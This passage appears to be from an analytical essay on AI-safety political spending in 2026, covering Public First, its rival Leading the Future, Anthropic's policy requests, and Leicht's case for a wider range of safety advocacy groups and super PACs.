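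Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders among the donors trying to buy policies that suit them. Public First therefore cannot expect people to see it as representing the public against the companies.

Only some of Anthropic's policy requests serve its business. In its July announcement, it asked for outside evaluations, fines and a government power to block dangerous models, all of which would apply to Anthropic too. It also asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. Those measures would protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

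Personal ties can also cause suspicion. Public First spent more than $950,000 to help Maloy in a Republican primary where both candidates wanted more openness about a proposed data center. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, noted that Stewart had held her seat before her and wondered whether he still controlled it. The group replied that she had worked on AI regulation, and she has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Nothing in the public record shows that Stewart chose her for personal reasons, but their connection made the accusation easy to make.

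A group's choice of candidates is better evidence of its intentions than the voters' choice, so the defeats of Republicans it backed do not make Public First partisan. Its rival, Leading the Future, supports both parties but can also look partisan because of its donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million across the election, mostly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues.

The losses will still leave Public First with fewer Republicans in Congress who owe it anything, just when an AI bill needs four Republican senators. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate and that its supporters should build a broad coalition. His advice is self-serving, because his network gains if Congress passes nothing strict, but he is right that a bill needs 60 votes.

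Public First's plans for 2027 and 2028 could make cooperation harder. According to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a report in Russian, the group wants to make AI a leading issue in the 2028 elections and to discredit and defeat industry-funded campaigns. If most of the candidates it attacks are Republicans, other Republicans will see it as an opponent, however its leaders describe it. Opposing a few industry-backed Democrats in primaries would make its claim to fairness more believable, but the group would also lose friends in the new majority.

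### Leicht's case for more kinds of safety group

Safety groups may soon have much more to spend. Leicht expects many employees of frontier AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and to want to spend some of the money on politics. He thinks they will find only a handful of organizations in Washington that can use it, and that most of these have the same strategy.

He considers it defensible to hold out for a better deal on preemption, but he objects that donors have almost no alternative. Someone who would accept limits on state laws in return for federal rules on frontier models has nobody to fund, and if a legislator proposes such a deal, nobody defends it. Large gifts reinforce the problem, because large donors look for an established group with experienced leaders, and each gift makes that group more established.

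Leicht also fears that spending too much money through one visible channel would provoke opponents and damage the whole cause. He would prefer a range of advocacy groups and super PACs, including some that could talk to presidential candidates in either party before 2028.

The Bores race partly supports his argument. If the FEC-based totals are right, Public First spent more than half of its primary money on one candidate, who lost. A donor who could choose among several networks might have spread the risk.

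However, there are good reasons to keep the money together. Leicht concedes that one organization has to make a bet and cannot cover every position, and that the existing groups do much good work. United advocates can also refuse a weak bill and hold out for a better one. If ten groups claim to speak for AI safety, a bill's sponsor can pick the one that asks for the least and advertise its endorsement.

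More groups would not necessarily mean more independence if employees of the same company fund all of them. Opponents called Humans First a front because of a loan from the Center for AI Safety.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that started in June 2026, increased the number of groups without adding the variety Leicht wants. Its founder said the aim was to counter industry groups like Leading the Future, which Public First was already doing. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Flint and also helped defeat Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

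A more useful addition would be a group that was free to accept a compromise on preemption and had some donors with no stake in AI companies. Donors could fund one for a single Congress and judge it by whether it won any Republican senator's support for a frontier AI bill.
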